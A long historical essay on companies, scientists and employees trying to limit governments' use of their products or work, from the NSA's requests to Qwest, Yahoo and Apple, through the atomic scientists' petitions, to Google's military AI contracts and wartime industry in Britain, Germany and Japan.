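Around 2001, the NSA asked American phone companies for their customers' calling records. Qwest, which served parts of 14 western states, refused. According to Truthdig's summary of a 2006 USA Today report, Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, wanted the NSA to take its request to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that approves such surveillance. Failing that, he wanted a letter of authorization from the Attorney General's office. The government agreed to neither. NSA officials told Qwest that it was the only big company holding out, much as the Army had told ITT, but Qwest still wouldn't hand over the records.

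Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, he said the company lost federal contracts after he turned down an NSA request on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* puts the claimed loss at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nacchio had a personal reason to make the claim. A jury had convicted him of insider trading in April 2007, and he argued that he had been optimistic about Qwest because he expected to win secret government work.

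Nobody has established whether Qwest lost the business in retaliation. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", according to emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie or Just Misunderstand* (2007). Henson's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (2007) reported that newly unsealed documents refuted it. But emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a commentary on the filings, pointed out that these documents dated from February and that Nacchio had since answered them. It also found no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal.

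The courts did not settle why Qwest lost its contracts either, because their rulings did not depend on the reason. The Tenth Circuit (2008) agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not hear Nacchio's classified evidence. Even if true, it could not clear him, since an executive who knows both good and bad secret news must not trade on either. The 2008 ruling overturned his conviction for another reason, but the Tenth Circuit's *US v. Nacchio* (2009) then upheld it.

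According to a 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General, NSA staff told companies after September 11 that taking part was voluntary. The report says the agency understood if some saw it as too great a liability, and several did. One company's top lawyer decided against helping after its chief executive had agreed. This is hard to reconcile with Nacchio's account, but it is the agency's own description, covers only requests made from October 2001, and doesn't name Qwest. The NSA may have been willing to accept refusals because three cooperative companies gave it access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the country.

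Some companies that cooperated asked to be compelled. In 2003, one of the three companies asked for a written opinion from the Attorney General and an order to comply, and it got both. After newspapers revealed the program in December 2005, another provider said it preferred a court order to a presidential request. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006. The state's conduct did change under the order, though only slightly. The NSA kept essentially the same access to phone records, but fewer people could see them and the Justice Department supervised more closely.

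### Yahoo's secret case, and immunity for those who complied

Court orders constrained the government more when it tried to use them to collect the contents of calls and emails. After the surveillance court took over in January 2007, the NSA went from monitoring 11,000 foreign phone numbers and email addresses under the program to monitoring 3,000. The agency found this unworkable. In August, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target.

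Yahoo began receiving such demands in November 2007 and refused them as unconstitutional, but the surveillance court ruled against it. DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) reports that the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly its annual revenue. The judge threatened a less specific fine, according to Talking Biz News, and Yahoo complied in May 2008. In the bargaining model, the government had raised L, the company's loss from refusing, so high that almost no condition could justify a refusal.

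Yahoo had to fight almost entirely in secret, and it lost its appeal in August 2008. A public version of the ruling came out in January 2009 but did not name Yahoo, according to ODNI (2014), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over users'* reports that the government got the court's permission to show other technology companies documents from the case to persuade them to comply. So Yahoo's resistance delayed the surveillance of its own customers by about six months and may have made surveillance easier to start at other companies.

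The phone companies that had cooperated after September 11 were by then facing dozens of lawsuits from customers. In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave them immunity for past help. A company qualified if it had a written request stating that the president had authorized the program and that officials had determined it was lawful. The NSA had given roughly these assurances in its letters to the companies all along. A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

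Qwest avoided legal trouble by refusing, but Congress later gave much the same protection to the companies that had agreed to help. This weakened the case for refusing in future, because a cautious general counsel could no longer argue as confidently that helping would be expensive. Oddly, the phone companies got this protection after mostly volunteering, while Thompson got none after being compelled to supply Agent Orange.

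### Apple's refusal

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but couldn't unlock it. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated guesses at the passcode. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

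Apple refused, though it was willing to hand over data it already held. It argued that the new software would endanger all its customers if it leaked, and that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company write it. Apple's condition concerned the design of its product more than its end use, since the company did not object to the FBI reading a dead killer's messages. Later that month, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a similar case about a drug dealer's phone.

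In late March, the government dropped the San Bernardino case because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. Apple had resisted for about six weeks and never had to write the software. The FBI got into the phone but did not get a precedent it could use against other companies. Apple had advantages that Yahoo lacked. It could argue its case in public, it faced no daily fine, and the government was relying on a 227-year-old law that did not mention software.

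### Who stayed out, and what changed

| Supplier | Condition | State's alternative | Outcome | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | None; it left when the contract ended | American Electric | Dow stayed out and the state bought elsewhere | Supply resumed within about two months |
| Thompson | Declined to bid | A DPA order | Thompson supplied the herbicide | Until the 1967 contract |
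| Hercules | Careful use, never written down | None needed | Courts found no such agreement | Never in force |
| RCA | Selection of foreign messages only | Two other telegraph companies | NSA searched for Americans too | Perhaps until 1964 |
| Qwest | Approval by a court or the Attorney General's office | Larger phone companies | Qwest stayed out and the program continued | Apparently still in force in 2006 |
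| Yahoo | No surveillance without warrants | Heavy fines | Yahoo complied | About six months |
| Apple | No software to defeat its own security | An outside party's method | Apple stayed out and the FBI opened the phone | Through the end of the case |

Dow, Qwest and Apple all avoided involvement, but the state got napalm, most of the phone records and the contents of the iPhone from other sources. Qwest denied the state the most, because only Qwest had its customers' records. The clearest case of a supplier changing the state's behavior is an unnamed phone company whose request for a court order led to tighter rules for the program, which otherwise continued.

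Suppliers rarely succeeded in these cases, but the sample is small and probably biased. An agency that accepts a supplier's limit without a dispute has no reason to announce it, so historians are more likely to hear about the disputes.

One supplier had more success outside national security. In 2011, the Danish drugmaker Lundbeck learned that American prisons were using its sedative pentobarbital in executions. It restricted distribution to approved buyers, who had to promise not to pass the drug on to prisons. Several states struggled to find supplies as a result. Some then turned to pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and others changed drugs. The restrictions therefore did much more to limit the use of Lundbeck's drug in executions than to limit executions themselves.

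### Who should decide?

Officials have a serious argument for rejecting end-use restrictions. Voters can remove the elected leaders who are responsible for the use of force, whereas a company's directors answer to shareholders, seldom know the military situation, and don't have to explain themselves to the family of a soldier who lacked a weapon. An infantry captain wrote to Dow that napalm had saved the lives of countless Americans. He may have been wrong, but it's not obvious why a chemical company should overrule him. And if every supplier could set its own limits, an army's options in a war would depend on its most cautious contractor.

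There is also no reason to assume that a supplier's restriction will be good, though people who favor companies restraining governments tend to imagine companies that share their values. Henry Ford's restriction would have denied engines to Britain in the summer of 1940, when it was fighting for survival.

The argument is weaker when elected leaders don't know what is happening. Tordella believed that no president after Truman had known about SHAMROCK, and he wasn't sure that any later Attorney General had either. Voters could hardly hold officials responsible for a program the officials hadn't heard of. Elections are also an imprecise way to judge a particular weapon or search. After Vietnam, the veterans could not recover damages from the government, and neither could the companies that had paid them.

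Most of the communications companies wanted legal authorization and didn't claim a right to overrule elected officials. The telegraph companies wanted an assurance that the program was legal, Qwest wanted a court or the Attorney General's office to approve the government's request, and Apple said the decision belonged to Congress. A democratic government can respect such conditions fairly easily, but it can also satisfy them by changing the law, as the US government did in 2007. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Anthropic's restrictions in 2026 are harder cases because they concerned uses the government considered lawful.

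## Could scientists and employees set limits from within?

Du Pont expressed no opinion on how the government should use the plutonium, but several of the Chicago scientists who had worked out how to make it held strong opinions. The scientists were also harder to replace than most companies, because very few people in 1945 understood nuclear reactors. The Air Force, by comparison, found another napalm supplier within about two months. Employees with skills as rare as the scientists' might be able to hold the state to a condition their employer never asked for.

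### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago laboratory, briefed his staff the next day, according to Atomic Archive. Nine days later, seven staff members finished a report objecting. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the group, which included Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium, and Leo Szilard, who had written the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, urging the government to begin work on atomic weapons.

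*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of United Nations representatives, before deciding whether to use it on Japan. Its argument was more strategic than moral. Scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics, so the United States would lose its monopoly within a few years. Only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, and other nations would be unlikely to trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning. If no agreement was possible, the scientists thought the case for using the bomb was even weaker, because its first use would start the race and the United States would gain by delaying it.

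They thought the United States could use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. An article in American Diplomacy (2001) blames Compton for the later belief that they had opposed any atomic attack.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton added a cover note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Within days, a panel of four leading project scientists, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the source for this account, adds that Stimson may never have seen the report. The Chicago group's scarce expertise gave them little influence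 when equally expert colleagues disagreed.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard then tried to reach President Truman directly. His draft of July 3, signed by 59 people at the Chicago laboratory, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. He softened it to attract more support, according to a note to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it. They ranged from Eugene Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory to junior chemists, research assistants and a technician.

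Another 67 people signed the petition at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, before the Army stopped it from circulating. Officers argued that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

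General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, from Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols to Groves himself. Groves kept it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), neither Stimson nor Truman ever received it. Secrecy also limited the number of possible signers, because most people on the project didn't know they were making a bomb.

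The petitioners asked for a condition but did not threaten to stop work, and by then a threat would have been weak. Szilard dated the petition July 17, the day after the first test explosion in New Mexico. Hanford was already producing plutonium, so a strike in Chicago would hardly have delayed the bomb. The same scientists had been nearly irreplaceable in 1942, but then they wanted the work to go faster. Franck and his colleagues wrote that fear of a German bomb had been the "compelling reason" for the hurry. Germany's defeat gave them a reason to object, but by that time the project depended on them much less.

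Some of them faced consequences for objecting. Groves looked for evidence against Szilard and wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British. Groves found nothing he could use. Government lists from about 1945 and 1946 divide the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used these lists for retaliation, which is plausible but not proven. Few signers kept working on weapons. Many could not get a security clearance, and others did not want to continue.

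Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, went further and left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Security officials accused him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). His timing was better than Szilard's, since the bomb was still months from completion, but one physicist could not stop the project. The ban also made it hard for anyone to follow his example.

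### The hydrogen bomb

In 1949 a group of scientists gave advice on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", before it existed. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission was considering whether to develop the new weapon. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told the president they thought one hydrogen bomb could destroy 100 square miles or more. The Franck committee had estimated about three square miles for an atomic bomb.

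The General Advisory Committee (1949), the commission's panel of scientific advisers, met on October 29 and 30, chaired by Oppenheimer. The members present unanimously opposed a crash program. Most of them signed an annex in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949), arguing that the danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage". Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement, calling the weapon evil in any light. The advisers also responded to the fear that the Soviet Union would build one first, saying that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

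Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb at the end of January 1950. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. They were eminent, and they had objected early and together, but they couldn't stop the project because the government could build the bomb with other people. Teller was eager to work on it. He had told Fermi in 1945 that scientists could delay such a weapon by some years but not prevent it. Du Pont soon agreed to build the reactors that would supply it.

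At a security hearing in 1954, the commission's lawyer asked Oppenheimer about the annex. According to TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that it had opposed the whole program and not just a crash effort. That June, the commission voted four to one to withdraw his security clearance. The charges also covered his past associations with Communists, so it is hard to say how much his opposition to the hydrogen bomb affected the decision. Still, later advisers could reasonably conclude that the government might hold unwelcome advice against them years afterward.

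### Lobbying Congress

Atomic scientists had more success in 1945 and 1946, when they tried to influence a law. In October 1945, Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission to control atomic energy. Many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it would keep research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked its penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. The scientists were divided again. Atomic Archive reports that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable.

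This time the opponents could speak in public. They wrote to newspapers, lobbied members of Congress, and sent the House committee handling the bill a large number of protests. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Guilty Men*. In November, they formed a national federation, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 (FAS's *Our History*). To support the campaign, Eugene Rabinowitch asked the Army in January 1946 to declassify the Franck Report, most of which he had drafted. The Army agreed, but *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that it first cut several passages with no technical content, including a sentence expressing the fear that other nations would see the United States as a new Germany.

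Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced one that put a civilian commission in charge. Groves opposed it, partly because it gave civilians custody of the weapons. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, as the Atomic Energy Act (Atomic Archive).

The federation regards itself as instrumental in this result, and it probably was, though it had powerful help. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had held up the first bill with a parliamentary maneuver, and McMahon had his own reasons for wanting a new one. It also helped that the war was over, so the scientists could again leave for universities, and the government needed some of them to stay. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Fermi making this point when he said that scientists were not unwilling to work for the government but unable to.

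The scientists' victory was limited. Congress amended the bill to give the military ample influence over weapons, according to EBSCO, and the final act still gave the government ownership of the field and kept strict secrecy. The scientists had changed who controlled the bomb but had not limited how many the country built or when it might use them. They also failed to achieve their larger aim, which Drueding (2004) describes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* as some form of international control.

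### Project Maven

Google's employees used their leverage more directly in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video in Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and at least 12 resigned. Managers resisted at first but then let the contract expire in March 2019. They also published principles in which the company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

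According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's work on Maven, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system. The employees changed what Google did but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the software.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. In December 2022, the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025, it removed the pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. A published principle is weaker than a contract because the company that wrote it can delete it without anyone else's agreement.

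### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's. Others at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter urging their leaders to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (The Decoder). More than 200 people had signed it by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI employees also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

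On April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They asked for a complete refusal because classified networks are cut off from the internet. Google would therefore be unable to check what the military did with its models, whereas RCA had never checked what the NSA did with its telegrams.

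Google signed anyway, and by May 1 the Pentagon had named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. A spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

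Some employees left over Google's Pentagon contract, but the company kept it. A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon work (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal. She used sick leave and vacation, then resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). EconoTimes cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

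### Why the same protest stopped working

One reason is that refusing had become more expensive for Google. Suppose, for illustration, that each resignation costs a company $1 million in hiring and delays. Six resignations would then outweigh a $5 million contract, but it would take more than 500 to outweigh a $500 million one. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, while the classified work could lead to a market worth tens of billions. The Pentagon had also just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, so Google had to consider what it might lose beyond the contract. Meanwhile, the number of signatures had dropped from about 4,000 to about 1,000.

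Google had also made protest harder to organize. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She thought layoffs had weakened employees too. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it. This was much milder than Groves's secrecy, but it similarly reduced the number of people who might object.

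The product was also different. Maven was a separate project that engineers could decline to join. Gemini is Google's main AI model, and the military uses the same general-purpose system that the company builds for everyone else. The researcher told Nolan that improvements he had pushed for might now help to harm people. An engineer who wants no part in this would have to stop improving Gemini altogether, and leaving would not remove a model already running on a classified network.

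Liguori is more optimistic, arguing that AI models need constant maintenance and that the labs could not withstand a strike. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the staff, she and current employees describe DeepMind's researchers as hard to replace and its managers as worried about losing them. They may be right, but nobody has tested this with a strike. Some of the employees want to organize soon because they expect automation to make them easier to replace.

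On November 12, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind for a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover at least 1,000 people. The organizers want Google to leave its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to give employees the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right would be easier to enforce than a published principle, but it would bind only Google, and the company could still give the work to people willing to do it. According to the employees, DeepMind holds that a union may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies its members work on.

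## Did companies fare differently in Britain, Germany and Japan?

Truman gave back the steel mills because the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the atomic scientists helped stop the May-Johnson bill because they could lobby Congress in public. Manufacturers in wartime Britain, Germany and Japan had fewer of these protections. If American suppliers owed their good terms mainly to American law and politics, companies in those countries should have done much worse.

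### Britain's sweeping powers

On May 22, 1940, with German troops at the Channel coast, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day. It authorized regulations requiring people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the disposal of the Crown. The U.S. Congress, by contrast, debated drafting civilian workers until 1945 but never passed a bill.

British ministers mostly left companies in private ownership. The government controlled materials and labor, and the Treasury taxed excess profits at 100 percent, so the state could decide what a firm made and recover most of its wartime gains without owning it. The government ran the railways but paid their shareholders an agreed sum and let them keep their shares. Parliament also kept some control over the regulations. In February 1943, for example, the King agreed to annul an amendment to one of them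 at the request of the House of Commons (Hansard, 1943).

Short Brothers, which made the Stirling bomber and the Sunderland flying boat, was a controversial exception. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Short Brothers*, Lord Geddes said the firm had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of labor to build a plane, while another company needed 40,000 for a comparable one. Lord Brabazon, a former Minister of Aircraft Production, said the government had put nearly three times the firm's own capital into it.

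The ministry tried milder measures first. It lent the firm staff, and two outside investigators reported that its senior management was weak. The ministry then proposed a new chairman, but the board rejected him and chose Sir Frederick Heaton instead. Heaton replaced Oswald Short, who became honorary life president, according to Grace's Guide's *Short Brothers and Harland*. When Heaton recommended changes, the board overruled him. The ministry next installed a controller, and soon heard that nobody could fix the firm without complete control of it. In March 1943, the minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, used Defence Regulation 78 to take over all the shares.

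Several members of Parliament asked why Cripps had not just taken over the management, as the government had with the railways. Cripps told the Commons that his power to requisition covered a company's physical assets but not its business (Hansard (1943)). Another reason, according to Brabazon, was that the owners might have sued for the damage to the firm's goodwill if the ministry had changed what the firm made while leaving it in private hands.

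The government paid 29 shillings and 3 pence for each ordinary share and 22 shillings and 3 pence for each preference share, the middle market prices on March 17 (Hansard (1943)). Shareholders could appeal to an independent accountant. Some also went to court, arguing that the government should pay extra because it had gained control of a whole company. In 1948, the House of Lords ruled that the government owed each shareholder only the value of his own shares.

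The shareholders also wanted to know if they would get the company back. Lord Teviot recalled that a junior minister, Harold Macmillan, had appeared to assure the Commons in 1941 that the regulation applied only in wartime. But the regulation had no provision for returning shares, and Cripps said he had to follow it as written. The state kept a controlling stake until 1989.

Some MPs feared that Cripps, a committed socialist, was nationalizing the aircraft industry by stealth. In May 1944, an MP who thought Short Brothers' output had risen under public ownership asked Cripps to take over the other aircraft makers too, and he answered "No, Sir" (Hansard (1944)).

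By then Cripps had bought one more company, Power Jets, which Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had founded with private investors in 1936 to develop his jet engine. The government had paid for most of the work and wanted a public research center whose results every engine maker could use. Whittle had suggested nationalizing the whole jet industry, but Cripps took only Power Jets, for £135,500, and left much larger competitors such as Rolls-Royce in private hands. The state was practically the company's only customer, so Power Jets was in a poor position to refuse. Whittle had given up his shares, and his main reward was a £100,000 government award in 1948. He and many of his engineers left in 1946, when the state merged the company into a research establishment that would not build engines for sale.

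### Hugo Junkers loses his patents and his company

Hugo Junkers built the first all-metal aircraft during the First World War and wanted to keep control of his research and designs. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002) traces his fights with three German regimes over that control. In 1917, the army forced him to merge with the Fokker company, but the partnership soon failed.

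The democratic Weimar Republic came closer to removing Junkers. In March 1932, his companies could not pay their debts. The Transport Ministry, their principal creditor, stopped its payments to the aircraft company during negotiations, and Byers concludes that it was using the delay to push him out. In May, he let a new company with independent managers take over aircraft production. He still had his patents, which military planners wanted for a pool that other manufacturers could use when Germany rearmed openly. That September, Junkers complained that officials were holding him "by the throat".

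So when Hitler came to power in January 1933, the state already had most of the leverage it needed. The new regime added the threat of prosecution, and Junkers signed over his patents. Later that year he had to give up majority stakes in his aircraft and engine companies, according to The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* (2015). The new head of aviation, Hermann Göring, may have had a personal motive, because Junkers had once refused him a job as a test pilot. Junkers also had to leave Dessau, where his factories were, according to the Deutsches Museum.

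On February 2, 1934, two policemen stopped Junkers, then 74, in a Munich park and took him to his house in the Alps. The police cut his telephone line, forbade him to contact his son or his lawyer, and allowed him to ski only with an escort. He died a year later. By 1938, the company, which still used his name, employed over 45,000 people. Leroy Hill also lost his position at Air Associates under government pressure, but he was not arrested.

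### The Ruhr steelmakers and their state competitor

Germany imported about three quarters of its iron ore, which made it vulnerable to a blockade. Göring, who ran Hitler's Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, wanted the Ruhr steelmakers to use ore from Salzgitter in northern Germany. The steelmakers thought this ore was too poor to smelt at a profit, and they feared being left with too many mills. American aircraft makers had a similar fear in 1940, and Congress addressed it by changing the tax rules.

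In July 1937, Göring created a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, to mine and smelt the ore. The private owners of the ore fields had to give them up for minority shares in it. The steelmakers discussed a joint response, but Göring knew their plans because he was tapping their telephones. Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, writes that their resistance ended when Göring threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on executives who opposed him.

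The Reichswerke was a slow and expensive substitute for private steel. It produced its first steel at Salzgitter in August 1940, three years after its founding, and its coal, iron and steel division lost money every year from 1939 to 1945. It grew mostly by absorbing companies in Austria, Czechoslovakia and other occupied countries, and by the end of 1941 it had about half a million workers. The steelmakers had probably been right about the ore, but this didn't help them, because Göring was willing to lose money to make the state less dependent on them.

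### How free were German companies?

Historians disagree about how much such cases say about German business in general. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms kept "ample scope to devise their own production and investment profiles", and that the state generally respected freedom of contract even for war projects. Their evidence includes the contracts. When the state wanted a plant that might be useless in peacetime, it usually let a company choose among several arrangements, such as a guaranteed price for the product or a lease on a state-owned plant. A company that expected a good peacetime market could take more of the risk and keep more of the profit. American companies had similar choices in 1940 and 1941. Buchheim and Scherner also point out that the regime seldom carried out its threats against business after the late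 1930s, and that it thought private owners would be more efficient.

Hayes agrees that the regime preferred paying companies to forcing them. But he thinks Buchheim and Scherner ignore how often officials threatened companies or stopped them from doing what they wanted.

Some of his best evidence of fear comes from a private meeting of industrialists in October 1938. Göring had demanded that industry earn another billion marks from exports in the coming year, and had threatened to appoint a commissioner with the power to seize parts of it if it did not. The minute-taker, probably the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, wrote that business had never been "in such danger as today". The regime did appoint a coal commissioner in 1939, with authority over output and distribution. His incompetence gave the mine owners a further reason to cooperate, since they did not want another commissioner like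 him.

According to Hayes, executives usually worried less about losing their factories than about the state helping a competitor. The chemical company IG Farben was slow to expand its production of synthetic fibers, so the regime helped set up five regional firms to compete with it. In 1940, IG Farben's executives argued for joining an aluminum project in Norway because the Reichswerke might take it on if they didn't.

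The state could block a company's own plans, as it did with the chemical company Degussa. In early 1939, Degussa wanted to build new plants for metallic sodium and hydrogen peroxide, two products in which it led the German market. It had the money, but the official responsible for chemicals, a former IG Farben employee, refused it building permits and materials until 1942, when it was too late to finish either plant before the war ended. Degussa believed that it lost its lead in sodium to IG Farben as a result.

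The rarity of takeovers after 1938 could mean that the threats were empty or that executives believed them and complied. Hayes argues for the second explanation by comparing three state ventures. In 1934, the government had to compel companies by decree to fund Brabag, a maker of synthetic fuel. In 1937, Göring needed only to threaten the steelmakers, and in 1941 companies joined a state-dominated oil venture without resistance. This sequence is suggestive, but the 1941 venture also offered companies a share of the oil in conquered Eastern Europe, so greed could explain their cooperation as well as fear could. The 1938 minutes are stronger evidence because they were written for colleagues, not for the regime or a postwar court.

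Hayes is persuasive about the largest companies, and he allows that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about small ones. The question is still open. Schanetzky notes in *Big Steel and World War II* that recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed, though companies had less and less freedom to act during the war, especially in occupied Europe.

Many German firms took part willingly and profited, including from forced labor. Some executives were committed Nazis, among them Willy Heidinger, the director of IBM's German subsidiary, according to *Corporations and the Nazi regime* (2021). Others disliked Nazi economic policy but took the opportunities it offered. Banks competed to finance the takeover of Jewish businesses, partly to keep the state from creating an agency to do it. IG Farben built a synthetic rubber plant at Auschwitz with the labor of concentration camp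 prisoners. Hayes doubts that the company would have chosen that site or worked at that pace without state pressure, but he finds that it expected synthetic rubber to be profitable in the long run.

If Buchheim and Scherner are right about how much freedom companies had, the executives who used forced labor have less of an excuse. A company that is able to refuse the state's demands will not necessarily do so to protect other people.

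### Japan and the business groups

Japan's government had broad legal powers but depended heavily on the companies it was trying to control. A 1938 law gave it authority over materials, labor and prices. In 1940, some officials proposed separating company management from ownership so that managers would work for the nation instead of shareholders. Business leaders attacked the plan as communist and got the government to weaken it.

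The government instead set up a control association for each major industry in 1941 and 1942 to allocate materials and production. Industry executives ran these associations; the president of Japan's largest steelmaker, for example, headed the one for steel. This gave the zaibatsu, large family-controlled business groups such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, considerable influence over the bodies that were supposed to control them.

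The Munitions Companies Act of October 1943 brought back part of the 1940 plan. Each company the government designated had to name an executive responsible for production. He could act without the shareholders' approval and answered to the government, which could dismiss him. In return, the government promised to cover losses on its orders and arranged bank loans for the companies. The executive was usually the company's existing president, so the act changed his legal duties more than who was in charge. The four largest business groups controlled about a tenth of Japan's corporate capital in 1937 and about a quarter by the end of the war.

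Nakajima Aircraft, one of Japan's two largest aircraft makers, stayed private until April 1945. By then, American bombing and the hurried dispersal of its factories had crippled production. The government took over the company's operations and renamed it the First Munitions Arsenal, but kept most of its managers. It handed the company back after Japan surrendered in August. The American occupation then broke up Nakajima and the big business groups, going much further than the Japanese state had during the war.

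### Comparing the four countries

| Country | Was the threat of expropriation credible? | Could the state build a substitute? | Did courts matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Temporary seizure was, by 1943; permanent loss was not | Usually, by paying another company, with some delay | Sometimes, but often too late |
| Britain | Yes, but the state paid and seldom did it | Often, since it had funded much of the capacity | Mainly on price |
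| Germany | Yes, for large companies | Yes, at a heavy loss | Not against the regime's leaders |
| Japan | Hardly, until 1945 | Not without the business groups | Very little |

Courts explain less of the difference than the American cases might suggest. British judges gave wartime owners little protection. In 1943, the Court of Appeal refused to second-guess officials who had requisitioned a food company's factory. Yet most British owners kept their companies, and the government paid the few it bought out. Ministers had to defend takeovers in Parliament, where members of the governing coalition questioned even a well-justified one. In Japan, neither the courts nor the legislature could do much to restrain the government, but companies kept most of their independence because the state could not run their factories without them.

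Germany is the main exception to the idea that a supplier is safe if the state needs it. The Ruhr steelmakers were very hard to replace, but Göring was ready to pay for a bad substitute and to prosecute anyone who obstructed him. Hugo Junkers was easier to remove because he was in debt and the state wanted his patents and factories more than him.

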